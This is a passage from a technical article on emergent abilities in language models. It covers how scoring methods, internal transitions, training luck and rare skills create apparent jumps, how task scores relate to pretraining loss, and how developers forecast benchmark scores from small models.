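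Wu and Lo's results limit how much all-or-nothing scoring can explain. When they used a continuous score based on the probability of the correct option, the jump in performance disappeared on a set of questions in Persian, but performance still rose sharply on MMLU and a set of arithmetic questions.

### Transitions inside the network

In some cases the network itself changes abruptly. The best-known example is the formation of induction heads. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier tokens, and an induction head is one that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. Once a story has mentioned Mrs Dursley, a model with induction heads predicts "Dursley" after the next "Mrs".

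*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports that induction heads form within a short window of training. The window didn't coincide with any scheduled change in the training settings, and it also appeared when the researchers trained small models on different data. They compared the loss on individual tokens in the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel before and after the window. The model became worse at predicting a token when the preceding token had earlier been followed by a different one. The average loss over billions of tokens combines these worse predictions with larger improvements on repeated patterns, and shows only a small net effect.

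*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes the same transition in a small network that had to choose the right label out of five. The network first learned to guess between the two labels that appeared in its context, for a loss of about 0.69 nats. The loss then dropped suddenly to almost zero, and accuracy reached 99.99%, just as the induction heads formed in the second layer. Cutting the first layer's direct connection to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, so the first layer's heads weren't solving the task on their own.

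Grokking is a more extreme case. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on small sets of generated problems, such as division in modular arithmetic. Some networks memorised their training problems while still performing at chance level on new ones, then learned to solve the new ones perfectly after much more training. The training loss can't reveal this change because it is already close to zero when the change begins.

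Grokking depends on how a network is set up as well as on the task. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on the algorithmic problems where it was first seen. Grokking is also an imperfect model of pretraining, because a network in pretraining usually sees most of its text only once or a few times and has less opportunity to memorise it.

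*Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) comes closer to pretraining conditions, because its networks saw each example only once. They did poorly on both training and test problems, then suddenly mastered the whole task. Before that, they had gradually learned internal features that did not yet improve their answers. Windows on Theory describes a similar result for parity problems, in which a network must determine whether certain digits in a string of zeros and ones contain an odd number of ones. The loss dropped abruptly, although the network's weights on the relevant digits had been growing steadily.

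These are small networks on artificial tasks, and it is unclear how often such abrupt changes happen in language models. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) argues that they happen throughout training and that averaging conceals them. If the loss on each skill falls in an S-shaped curve, and the model acquires many skills at different times, the average loss falls smoothly.

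Kangaslahti and colleagues looked for hidden breakthroughs in a model that learned to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped examples whose loss fell at the same time, the groups reflected which digit of the sum the model had to predict, but didn't separate the sums that involved carrying. They then divided each change in loss among different directions in the model's parameters. They estimated each direction's share by multiplying the slope of the loss in that direction by the distance the parameters had moved along it, with a correction for curvature. With this breakdown, the examples that required carrying formed their own groups. The method also found interpretable groups in English text. It requires copies of the model saved throughout training, so it identifies breakthroughs only after they have happened.

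Examining what the model writes takes fewer resources. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) tracks features of the output, such as its vocabulary, and reports reorganisations that do not appear in standard loss curves.

### Luck in training

Most charts of ability against scale show a single training run at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the training data. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers.

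At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters, one that did well and one that did badly. As size increased, the proportion of successful runs rose gradually. A chart with one run per size would have shown a jump at the first size whose run landed in the successful cluster, and that size would have varied from seed to seed. There was also a real threshold at a smaller size. Successful runs first appeared at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer, well before most runs succeeded.

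Zhao and colleagues checked whether exact-match scoring had created the clusters by replacing it with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any single token of the answer. They still found the clusters with this measure.

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so researchers approximated this with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a public model with half a billion parameters. They randomised its last attention layer and its output layer 80 times and continued training each version on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU questions in the mix, most versions scored near zero on MMLU. With 10%, one cluster stayed near zero and another scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing among four options. With more than 20%, every version scored around the guessing level or higher. A model with 1.5 billion parameters consistently reached that level with only 10%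 MMLU questions.

In the half-billion-parameter versions trained on the 10% mix, the loss on MMLU questions also formed separate clusters, even though the training loss across the 80 runs had a single smooth peak. This is unusually direct evidence that the average loss can conceal an abrupt difference between models, and that using a continuous metric won't always remove that difference. The difference was modest, though. The models in the lower cluster hadn't learned to reply in the multiple-choice format, and most of those in the upper cluster had learned little more than that. Another limitation is that randomising two layers of a finished model is only a rough substitute for repeating its pretraining.

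### Many small steps

A large, real jump in ability can barely change the average loss if the skill is rarely needed. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 10,000, and acquiring it cuts the loss on those tokens by 3 nats. This multiplies the probability of the correct token by about 20, for instance from 4.5% to 90%, so the model goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding. Yet the average loss falls by only 3/10,000, or 0.0003 nats. In the earlier Chinchilla example, ten times the compute lowered the loss from 1.940 to 1.866 nats, about as much as acquiring 250 such skills would.

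*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the whole loss curve consists of such steps. In this theory, predicting text requires a very large number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta, each of which a model either has or lacks. The theory assumes that models learn the most frequently useful quanta first and that usefulness follows a power law, so that the k-th quantum helps with a share of tokens proportional to k^−(α+1).

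If lacking a quantum costs the same amount of extra loss on every token that needs it, a model that has learned the first n quanta has a reducible loss proportional to the combined frequency of all the others:

reducible loss ∝ Σ k^−(α+1), summed over all k greater than n

This sum is close to the integral of k^−(α+1) from n to infinity, which is proportional to n^−α. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size. The reducible loss then falls as a power law in model size with exponent α, even though the model learns each quantum in a single step.

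The theory also predicts how loss falls with data. If a model must see some minimum number of examples to learn a quantum, a quantum that is half as frequent takes twice as much data. The number of quanta learned then grows as D^(1/(α+1)), which makes the exponent for data α/(α+1). This is always smaller than the exponent for model size, but in two published fits the data exponent is larger. From the size exponent of Kaplan and colleagues, 0.076, the theory predicts a data exponent of 0.071, but they measured 0.095. From the 0.35 in the 2024 refit of the Chinchilla formula, it predicts 0.26, compared with a fitted 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also notes the theory's tendency to underestimate the data exponent and proposes a "Domino" model, in which the number of skills learned grows in proportion to training time. That makes the two exponents equal, which is closer to published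 results.

Michaud and colleagues showed that abrupt changes can average into a smooth curve, using a dataset they built for the purpose. It combined 500 parity problems whose frequencies followed a power law. The loss on each problem stayed flat and then dropped, while the average loss over all 500 fell smoothly as a power law.

The evidence from real language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about 10 million individual tokens for the Pythia models, a public family of models of different sizes trained on the same text. The loss dropped sharply at one particular model size on some tokens, but improved over several sizes on most. The theory can explain this if most tokens depend on several quanta, but we would also expect gradual improvement if there were no quanta. The sharp drops could be noise, since the measurements covered only one training run per size. Michaud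 and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything models learn is discrete.

They also tried to find the quanta by taking 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouping those that would push its parameters in similar directions during training. Many groups corresponded to a recognisable skill, such as continuing a numbered sequence. The sizes of the groups fell with rank at a slope of about −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The theory predicted −1.08, based on the exponent of 0.083 at which the models' loss fell with size. This agreement is a weak test of the theory. The 0.083 describes the total loss, but the theory's power law applies to the reducible loss. The Chinchilla exponent of 0.35, which does apply to the reducible loss, would give a slope of −1.35, which is also within the margin of error.

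Other researchers have kept the idea of separate skills but dropped some of the assumptions. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) suggests that networks learn these skills gradually and in parallel, which would mean fewer hidden jumps. Skills may also depend on one another. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the theory to training runs that repeat limited text. Repetition adds no new rare skills, so the benefit of a larger model depends on how much distinct text is available.

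The rare-skill calculation holds whether or not the quanta theory is right, because it needs only one skill that matters on few tokens.

### Which jumps a developer could see coming

Jumps that come from all-or-nothing scoring are the easiest to forecast. If a model assigns a probability of 0.80 to each token of the correct 20-token answer, and each new generation halves the loss on that answer, the success rate rises from 1% to 11% and then to 33%. A developer who has measured the first two models can calculate the third figure. The developer needs a set of questions with known answers, and either the model's probabilities for those answers or enough samples to detect a very low success rate.

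Many real tasks don't come with such answers. The Windows on Theory post points out that people may not know how to break a complex task into simpler, predictable steps until somebody has solved it. So a developer could predict the next model's loss exactly and still not know which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the compute cannot.

Separating easy questions from hard ones should also reveal cancelling trends before the overall score jumps. Wu and Lo tried this with a method they call Slice-and-Sandwich, which uses only models below the jump. They fitted one curve to the easy questions and another to the hard ones, extended both, averaged them and converted the result into accuracy. On MMLU, arithmetic and the Persian questions, this predicted the rise better than a single S-shaped curve fitted to the overall score. But Wu and Lo made these forecasts after the jump had been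 observed. They located it by hand and chose the form of each curve after seeing the patterns they wanted it to capture.

Predicting a transition inside the network depends on knowing what to measure. The growing weights in the parity experiments would have given early warning, but the researchers already knew which digits mattered. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about an ability that no model has shown yet.

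If the quanta theory is right, measuring the loss on a single skill would show the jump when it happened, but not before. Michaud and colleagues suggest forecasting the jump by estimating how often the skill would help predict the training text. If models learned one skill from 100 billion tokens, a skill that is useful a tenth as often should take about a trillion. Such estimates are hard to make for a skill that nobody has identified in a model, and the theory's record on data exponents is a reason to treat them as rough.

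*Grouped Loss may disfavor discontinuous capabilities*, a forum post, proposes changing the training objective to make abrupt jumps in ability less frequent. Developers would group training examples by skill and add up the squares of the groups' losses, which would push the model to improve most where it is weakest. The proposal is untested. A commenter argued that changing how often a model encounters each kind of task could alter what it learns, and might prevent some abilities from developing. The post's author came to see the approach as brittle and likely to reduce performance too much.

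Variation between training runs limits how accurate all these forecasts can be. Zhao and colleagues could estimate the probability of success at each size because they had 200 runs. Nobody can afford that many runs of the largest models, so a developer would have to estimate that probability from smaller models.

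## Task ability plotted against loss

Charts in which an ability appears suddenly usually have model size or training compute on the horizontal axis. Neither quantity alone determines how well a model predicts text. Under the original Chinchilla constants, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla has a predicted loss of 1.94 nats per token. A 280-billion-parameter model trained with the same compute would see only 350 billion tokens and have a predicted loss of 1.98. The larger model would probably be worse, and its scores would look puzzlingly low on a chart with size on the axis.

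Plotting task scores against loss should remove this scatter. If loss captures what matters about pretraining, models of every size will fall on one curve for each task. They may not, because loss is an average over all kinds of text, while a task score depends on the probabilities a model assigns to particular answers. Two models with the same loss could therefore score differently on exam questions.

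### One curve for models of different sizes

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, by Zhengxiao Du and colleagues at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, tested this on models with the same design, tokenizer and training text, which had four English tokens for every Chinese one. In the first experiment, the researchers trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each. They tested checkpoints, or copies of each model saved about every 43 billion tokens, which gave about 60 to 70 data points per model.

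In a second experiment, the researchers trained 28 smaller models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 billion to 500 billion tokens. This let them test finished models rather than only checkpoints from the middle of a long run. The two aren't equivalent, even when trained on the same amount of text, because developers make smaller and smaller adjustments to the parameters as a run nears its end.

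Du and colleagues used the loss on training text rather than held-out text. The two losses should be close, because 93.4% of the documents appeared only once in training.

The models took twelve tests, made up of six kinds of task in English and Chinese versions:

- trivia questions to answer from memory
- choosing the likeliest continuation of a described event
- reading comprehension
- working out what a pronoun refers to
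- exam questions (MMLU in English, C-Eval in Chinese)
- mathematics word problems (GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, and a Chinese translation of it)

On each test, the points from the three large models lay along a single curve, and those from the 28 smaller models mostly did too. When the researchers plotted scores against compute instead, the three large models fell on different curves on most tests. The combined loss predicted the Chinese scores as well as the English ones, although only a fifth of the text was Chinese.

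Du and colleagues also checked two families of models that other developers had trained. For Meta's LLaMA models, they read the losses and scores off published charts of six tasks. The four sizes of model, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, mostly followed a single trend, but during the first 10% of its training the largest model did worse than smaller models with the same loss. They suggest that smoothing in the published charts may be responsible, but they had no checkpoints to test this. The Pythia models fell on one curve on each of the six tasks the researchers examined.

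In all these runs, developers lowered the loss by adding parameters or new text. As good new text runs short, developers increasingly reuse what they have, and lowering the loss this way might not bring the same abilities. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, July 2026) compared training on the text once, training on it repeatedly, and training on it alongside paraphrases. Another language model wrote up to 16 paraphrases of each document, for example as a table or a list of questions and answers. The models had 14 million to 600 million parameters. They trained on 30 million to 30 billion tokens of original text from Dolma-3, a public collection, and on up to 120 billion repeated or paraphrased tokens.

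Qin and colleagues measured loss in bits per byte on held-out Dolma-3 documents and compared it with two measures of ability. One was mean accuracy on five fairly easy tests, including reading comprehension and predicting the last word of a passage. The other was the bits per byte of the correct answer on harder tests, such as GSM8K and programming problems, because accuracy on those was close to random at this scale. On each measure, runs of every size and strategy fell on a single curve, and this also held for each test separately.

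The accuracy result extends the single curve to a new case, since paraphrasing changes the style of the training text as well as its amount. The result on harder tests is weaker evidence, because those tests were scored by the bits per byte of a correct answer, which is itself a loss, and it is less surprising that one loss predicts another. The largest of these models is less than a fiftieth the size of Du and colleagues' largest. All the runs started from the same collection of text, whereas most cases in which the single curve fails involve models that differ in their training text, design or later training.

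### Tasks that stay at chance until a threshold

The shape of the curve relating score to loss varied between tests. On eight of Du and colleagues' twelve tests, scores rose steadily as the loss fell, starting from the weakest checkpoints. The correlations between score and loss ran from −0.96 to −0.99, where −1 would mean a perfectly straight line. On the other four tests, MMLU, C-Eval and the two mathematics tests, all three large models scored at chance until their loss reached about 2.2 nats, and then improved gradually. The 28 smaller models scored close to chance on these four throughout.

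Du and colleagues think the difference comes from how hard the tasks are. RACE, the English reading test, and MMLU both consist of multiple-choice questions with worked examples in the prompt. But RACE supplies the article that contains the answer, while MMLU requires knowledge of law, history or computer science.

The shared threshold is less striking because two of the four tests are the same mathematics problems in two languages, and the other two are both general exams. The thresholds differ in other models. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) studied checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, a public family of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. These models began to score above chance on GSM8K at a loss of 1.98 nats and on MMLU at 1.81 nats.

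The loss threshold also depends on the text used to measure the loss. OpenLLaMA models began to score above chance on MMLU at a loss of 1.81 nats on their own training text, which corresponded to 2.23 nats on C4. A threshold of 2.2 therefore can't be applied to another family of models.

### Do the thresholds survive continuous scoring?

All-or-nothing marking can create apparent jumps, so Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. One was the probability that the model gave to the correct option, which stayed flat and then rose at the same loss as accuracy did.

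The second was the Brier score, where lower is better. For four options, it is the sum of the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct values, 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. This score improved before the threshold, but Du and colleagues show that it can improve without the model getting better at the task. A model that always gives option A a probability of 1 scores 0 when A is correct and 2 when it isn't, so it averages 1.5 if each option is correct equally often. A model that always gives every option 25% scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. The second model's score is half the first's, though neither model uses the question. Only a score below 0.75 shows that a model has learned something about the task, and the models reached such scores only after the threshold.

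They apply the same argument to the BIG-Bench tasks on which Schaeffer and colleagues had removed jumps by using the Brier score. They suspect that the published scores are divided by the number of options, in which case uniform guessing would score between 0.16 and 0.25, depending on the task. If they are right, only the largest model beat guessing, and the jump remains.

Mengzhou Xia and colleagues found that the perplexity of the correct option falls smoothly on almost all BIG-Bench tasks. Du and colleagues reply that the perplexity of the wrong options falls too, and that the two perplexities diverge only late in training. So a model can get better at predicting the language of exam answers for a long time before it can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

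Snell and colleagues also found thresholds with a probability-based score on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. Together, the two studies make it unlikely that the scoring method alone produces the MMLU threshold. They provide less evidence about GSM8K, because neither study rescored it this way and its questions require several steps that must all be right.

### Emergence defined by loss

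Du and colleagues propose to call an ability emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower pretraining loss have it. If scores are rescaled so that chance is zero, the definition becomes:

score = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

L is the loss, η is the threshold, and f is a function that rises as the loss falls. The older definition, based on model size, follows from this one. For a fixed amount of training text, loss falls with size as L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ now includes the extra loss from limited data. Setting this equal to η and solving for N gives the size at which the ability appears:

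N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

More training text lowers L∞, so a smaller model can reach the threshold. With a hypothetical threshold of 2.2 and the original Chinchilla formula, a model trained on 300 billion tokens would need about 2.5 billion parameters, and one trained on 1.4 trillion tokens would need about 1.1 billion. The definition therefore explains how an ability that once seemed to require a very large model can appear in a smaller one. Du and colleagues give the example of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, which outscored GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute. They attribute this to more training text and better filtering.

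The definition is less useful for abilities that no model has yet shown. Suppose one model has a loss of 2.6 and another 2.3, and both score 25% on a test with four options, as expected from guessing. The threshold could be at 2.2, at 1.9, or below the lowest loss any model can reach. Du and colleagues conclude that extrapolating from models with higher loss can't predict every ability, and that further thresholds aren't guaranteed at larger scales.

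Once one model has crossed the loss threshold for an ability, the developer knows roughly what loss that ability requires, at least for models with the same training text, tokenizer and design. The developer can then use a scaling law to find the combination of model size and data that reaches that loss with the least compute.

### Why average scores follow a straight line

Other researchers have found no thresholds. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, compared 31 public models, most with between 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. The models came from many developers and had different tokenizers, designs and training texts. The researchers measured loss in bits per character, which for English is almost the same as bits per byte, on about 330 million characters of web pages, computer code and mathematics papers. They used text from 2023,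 the newest available, to reduce the chance that the models had trained on it. They also limited every model to 1,900 tokens of context, because a longer context lowers the loss without helping on short questions.

Average scores on twelve benchmarks fell almost linearly as bits per character rose. The correlation was −0.93, and the models' scores were typically about 3 percentage points from the line, a difference that rewording a prompt can also produce. The relationship is far stronger than the one Schaeffer and Koyejo found among models that differed only in their tokenizers, probably because the 31 public models cover a much wider range of ability.

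The strength of the correlation depended on the text used to measure loss. MMLU scores had a correlation of −0.89 with loss on web pages and −0.93 with loss on textbooks. The relationship was much weaker when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with loss on web pages, or general knowledge scores with loss on code. They also left the Qwen models out of the mathematics fit, after a separate test suggested that these models had trained on some of the benchmark material, which would help explain why they scored above the line. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) objects that earlier work treats code as a kind of natural language, despite its strict syntax and formally defined abstractions, and argues that the relationship needs to be studied separately for code.

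The straight line and the thresholds are compatible, mainly because the two studies cover different ranges of ability. Huang and colleagues chose well-trained models that probably already had the abilities being tested, and they warn that their result may not hold for models without them. In the formula above, they measured f, the part of the curve below the threshold loss, and found it nearly straight. Du and colleagues' weaker checkpoints lie on the flat part, above the threshold.

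A strong correlation doesn't show whether the relationship is a line or a curve with a flat stretch. On MMLU, Du and colleagues found a correlation of −0.90 for a curve with a flat stretch, and Huang and colleagues found −0.89 for what they describe as a line.

Averaging scores across tasks with different thresholds can also produce a straight line. The table uses four invented tasks whose scores start to rise above chance at different losses. Each score rises from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect) as the loss falls by 0.4 nats.

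| Loss | Task A | Task B | Task C | Task D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12.5 |
| 2.2 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 37.5 |
| 2.0 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 62.5 |
| 1.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 87.5 |

The average rises by 25 points at every step, although no single task does. Averaging is probably not the main reason Huang and colleagues found a linear relationship, since most of their individual benchmarks were also close to linear. But the example shows that a linear average is no evidence against thresholds in individual tasks. A developer who relied on the average could miss a task that was about to rise above chance.

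The question format may also matter. Huang and colleagues gave the models MMLU questions without the list of options, then checked which option the models assigned the highest probability as a continuation. A model can do well on this version without being able to handle the lettered format. In the usual version, a model could have learned an answer and still score at chance because it can't match the answer to a letter.

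### Fine-tuning moves the threshold

Snell and colleagues examined how much a threshold depends on the way researchers draw out an ability. They tested the OpenLLaMA checkpoints on four benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which asks whether sentences are grammatical. They first used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a handful of worked examples and the model itself doesn't change. They then fine-tuned the checkpoints on examples of each task and tested them again. To locate each threshold, they fitted a flat line that bends upwards at a loss of E:

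score = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

B is the score before the threshold and A is the slope after it.

After fine-tuning, models began to score above chance at a higher pretraining loss, so weaker models could now do so. More fine-tuning data raised this threshold further. The shift was the same for models of different sizes with the same pretraining loss, so performance plotted against loss still followed a single curve after fine-tuning.

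If a checkpoint scores at chance when prompted but well above it after fine-tuning, the few-shot score understated what its pretraining made possible. The clearest case is MMLU, where the smallest fine-tuning set was a sixteenth the size of the test set, or about 880 questions. That is too few to teach a model much law, history and computer science, so any improvement on new questions must come largely from knowledge it already had. On this view, the threshold partly reflects when a prompt becomes enough to bring out that knowledge. A developer who tests for a dangerous ability only with prompts could wrongly conclude that a model lacks it.

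Further experiments on MMLU complicate the explanation that the ability only needs the right prompt to appear. Going from no worked examples to five barely moved the threshold. Prefix tuning, which trains a set of artificial inputs to place before the question and leaves the model itself unchanged, also barely moved it. Changing the model's own parameters had a larger effect. Even the most restricted form of LoRA, which fine-tunes a model through small, simple changes to its weights, moved the threshold about as far as full fine-tuning.

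The success of such a small change suggests, but doesn't prove, that most of the required machinery was already in place. Snell and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning brings out an existing ability or speeds up a change that further pretraining would have produced. Fine-tuning also moved the threshold without removing it, so elicitation explains only part of the threshold.

The shift gives developers a way to predict a threshold before any model has crossed it. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter checkpoints on different amounts of data, D, and fitted the position of the bend, E, with the formula E = k × (log D)^α + C. They then extended the curve down to the handful of examples in a few-shot prompt. The table compares their predictions with the thresholds they later found using the larger models. The last column shows how much more compute went into the first model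 past the threshold than into the largest model needed for a successful prediction.

| Benchmark | Predicted threshold | Actual threshold | Lead in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 3.9× |
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 4.3× |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 1.9× |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 2.3× |

They counted a prediction as successful if it came within 0.1 nats. That is a generous margin, since 0.1 nats separates the 13-billion-parameter model from the 34-billion-parameter model in Meta's Llama 2 family. The predictions were also sensitive to the data used to make them. Without the two largest sets of fine-tuning examples, the error on MMLU grew from 0.04 to 1.02 nats.

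Snell and colleagues also tried the method on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. Every Llama 2 model they tested solved fewer than 1 in 500 of them. They predicted that a model trained on the same data would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of roughly 250 billion to 500 billion. The largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion, so they could not check the prediction.

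## Forecasting benchmark scores from loss

A developer planning an expensive training run wants to know what benchmark score the finished model will get. The usual way to forecast the score from loss has two steps. First, the developer trains a set of small models and fits a scaling law to their losses to predict the large model's loss. The developer then fits a curve relating the small models' benchmark scores to their losses and reads off the score at the predicted loss.

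Both steps extrapolate from small models. The scaling law has to hold at a much larger scale, and the curve relating score to loss has to keep its shape at losses lower than any small model has reached. The curve also changes with the training data, so the small models need to train on the same text as the large one.

### The formulas and a worked forecast

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three public collections of text. Their work first appeared in 2024. For the loss, they started from the Chinchilla formula, assumed that its two exponents are equal, and rewrote it in terms of compute, C, and the number of training tokens per parameter, M. Since C = 6ND and M = D/N, N equals √(C/6M) and D equals √(CM/6). Substituting these gives:

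L = E + (a × M^η + b × M^−η) × C^−η

The exponent η is half the Chinchilla exponent. The formula includes M because developers often train a small model on far more text than is compute-optimal, since a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. In the formula, this extra training multiplies the reducible loss by a constant and leaves the exponent unchanged. The measured losses fit this pattern well for M from 20 to 640.

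For the scores, they used the average error on a set of tasks, meaning the share of answers that are wrong:

error = ε − k × e^(−γL)

The constant ε is the error of a model with a very high loss, and k and γ set how quickly the error falls as the loss decreases. If ε and k are both 1 and γ is the number of tokens in the answer, this is the formula for all-or-nothing scoring. Gadre and colleagues fitted all three constants freely because they averaged over many kinds of task.

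For models trained on the RedPajama collection, Gadre and colleagues give these constants:

L = 1.84 + (212 × M^0.136 + 367 × M^−0.136) × C^−0.136

error = 0.857 − 2.21 × e^(−0.715L)

They used the method to forecast the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 17 tasks. The model trained on 138 billion tokens, so M is 20 tokens per parameter and C is about 5.7 × 10²¹ operations. The bracketed term is 563 and C^−0.136 is 0.0011, so the reducible loss is 0.62 and the total loss is 2.46 nats. At that loss, the other formula gives an error of 0.857 − 0.381, or 47.6%. The table adds two of the smaller models used in the fit and a hypothetical larger one, all with M = 20.

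| Parameters | Compute (operations) | Loss from the formula | Average error from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 billion | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 3.17 | 62.8% |
| 1.4 billion | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 2.79 | 55.7% |
| 6.9 billion | 5.7 × 10²¹ | 2.46 | 47.6% |
| 22 billion | 5.7 × 10²² | 2.29 | 42.8% |

The real 6.9-billion-parameter model's average error was within 0.05% (about 0.02 percentage points) of the forecast. This accuracy was partly luck. The forecast of the model's loss was off by 0.7%, or 0.017 nats, which at that point on the curve relating loss to error changes the average error by about half a percentage point. The curve must therefore have been off by nearly the same amount in the opposite direction.

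Other results give a better idea of the method's accuracy. The forecasts had relative errors of 0.14% and 2.94% for 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on the other two collections, and 3.6% for a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens. In absolute terms, each forecast was off by less than two percentage points.

The forecast depended heavily on the largest model in the fit. When Gadre and colleagues left out the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the relative error of the RedPajama forecast rose from 0.05% to 10.64%, a miss of about five percentage points. That is large because the formula predicts an improvement of only eight points between 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. The models used to fit the loss formula took about 100 hours of processor time, compared with about 1,000 for those used to fit the error formula.

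Taken literally, the formulas also imply that no amount of compute would bring the average error below 26%, because they put a floor of 1.84 on the loss. The fitted floor is the least reliable constant in a scaling law, so the 26% limit is weak evidence of what much larger models could do.

### Small errors on a steep curve

The exponential curve is fairly gentle over the range in the table. The curve for a single multiple-choice test can be much steeper. It often has an S shape, with scores near chance at high loss, a rapid rise, and a flat stretch as the model approaches a perfect score. A sigmoid function describes this shape:

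accuracy = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(s(L − m)))

Here c is the score from guessing, m is the loss at the midpoint of the rise, and s is the steepness. The table uses invented values of 0.25 for c, 1.0 for m and 10 for s, and each loss forecast in it is 0.05 nats too low.

| True loss | Predicted loss | True accuracy | Forecast accuracy | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.35 | 26% | 27% | 1 point |
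| 1.00 | 0.95 | 63% | 72% | 9 points |
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 99% | 99% | under 1 point |

The same error in the loss changes the forecast score about ten times as much in the middle of the score's rise as at either end. Forecasts are therefore least reliable while models are gaining the ability, when developers most need them.

Fitting the curve is also harder if all the small models are at the flat, high-loss end. In this example, any model with a loss above 1.4 scores between 25% and 26%, so the developer needs some models with a lower loss to locate the midpoint.

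### Forecasts from 2023 and 2024

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early forecast of performance on a single benchmark. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI used models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute to predict how often the model would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. OpenAI predicted the average logarithm of the success rate directly from compute, without using loss as an intermediate step.

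OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The report shows an accurate forecast for one group and describes the forecasts for the others as almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. Leaving out the hardest problems made forecasting easier, because the method needs small models to solve the problems at least some of the time.

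*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a two-step forecast for Meta's 405-billion-parameter model. The forecast used small models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters, trained with up to 10²² operations. Meta first predicted the loss on the correct answers to ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, rather than the loss on general text. It then converted this loss into accuracy with a sigmoid. The forecast slightly underestimated the final model's accuracy, but the paper doesn't give the size of the error.

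Training the 405-billion-parameter model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, about 3,800 times as many as the largest of the small models. But the sigmoid didn't have to extend that far, because Meta also fitted it to the older Llama 2 models. The largest of those had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8 × 10²³ operations, so the new model used only about 45 times as many. The result is good evidence that loss on the answers can be extrapolated a long way on this benchmark, but weaker evidence that the shape of the accuracy curve can be predicted from small models alone.

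Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, also used the loss on a task's answers as the intermediate step. They trained a "ladder" of small models to predict the scores of two larger ones, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion. The ladder took about 1% of the compute used to train the two larger models. The forecasts for both models were within two percentage points of the actual scores on four multiple-choice tests, but the average error on four others was 6.9 points.

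All these forecasts are for models from 2023 and 2024, on tasks made up of short questions or small programs. The forecasts for single benchmarks didn't use general pretraining loss. OpenAI used compute, while Meta and Bhagia et al. used the loss on the benchmark answers. Their success shows that some benchmark scores are predictable, but it is weaker evidence on whether pretraining loss is the right quantity to predict them from.

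### Averages and single tasks

Gadre and colleagues did use general loss, and their forecasts were much less accurate for single tasks than for averages. The table gives the relative error for the 6.9-billion-parameter models. ARC-Easy contains the easier science questions from the same source as ARC Challenge, LAMBADA tests prediction of the last word of a passage, and HellaSwag tests selection of the most likely continuation of a description.

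| Training text | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29% | 15% | 80% | 0.1% |
| RedPajama | 5% | 14% | 26% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26% | 17% | 82% | 2.9% |

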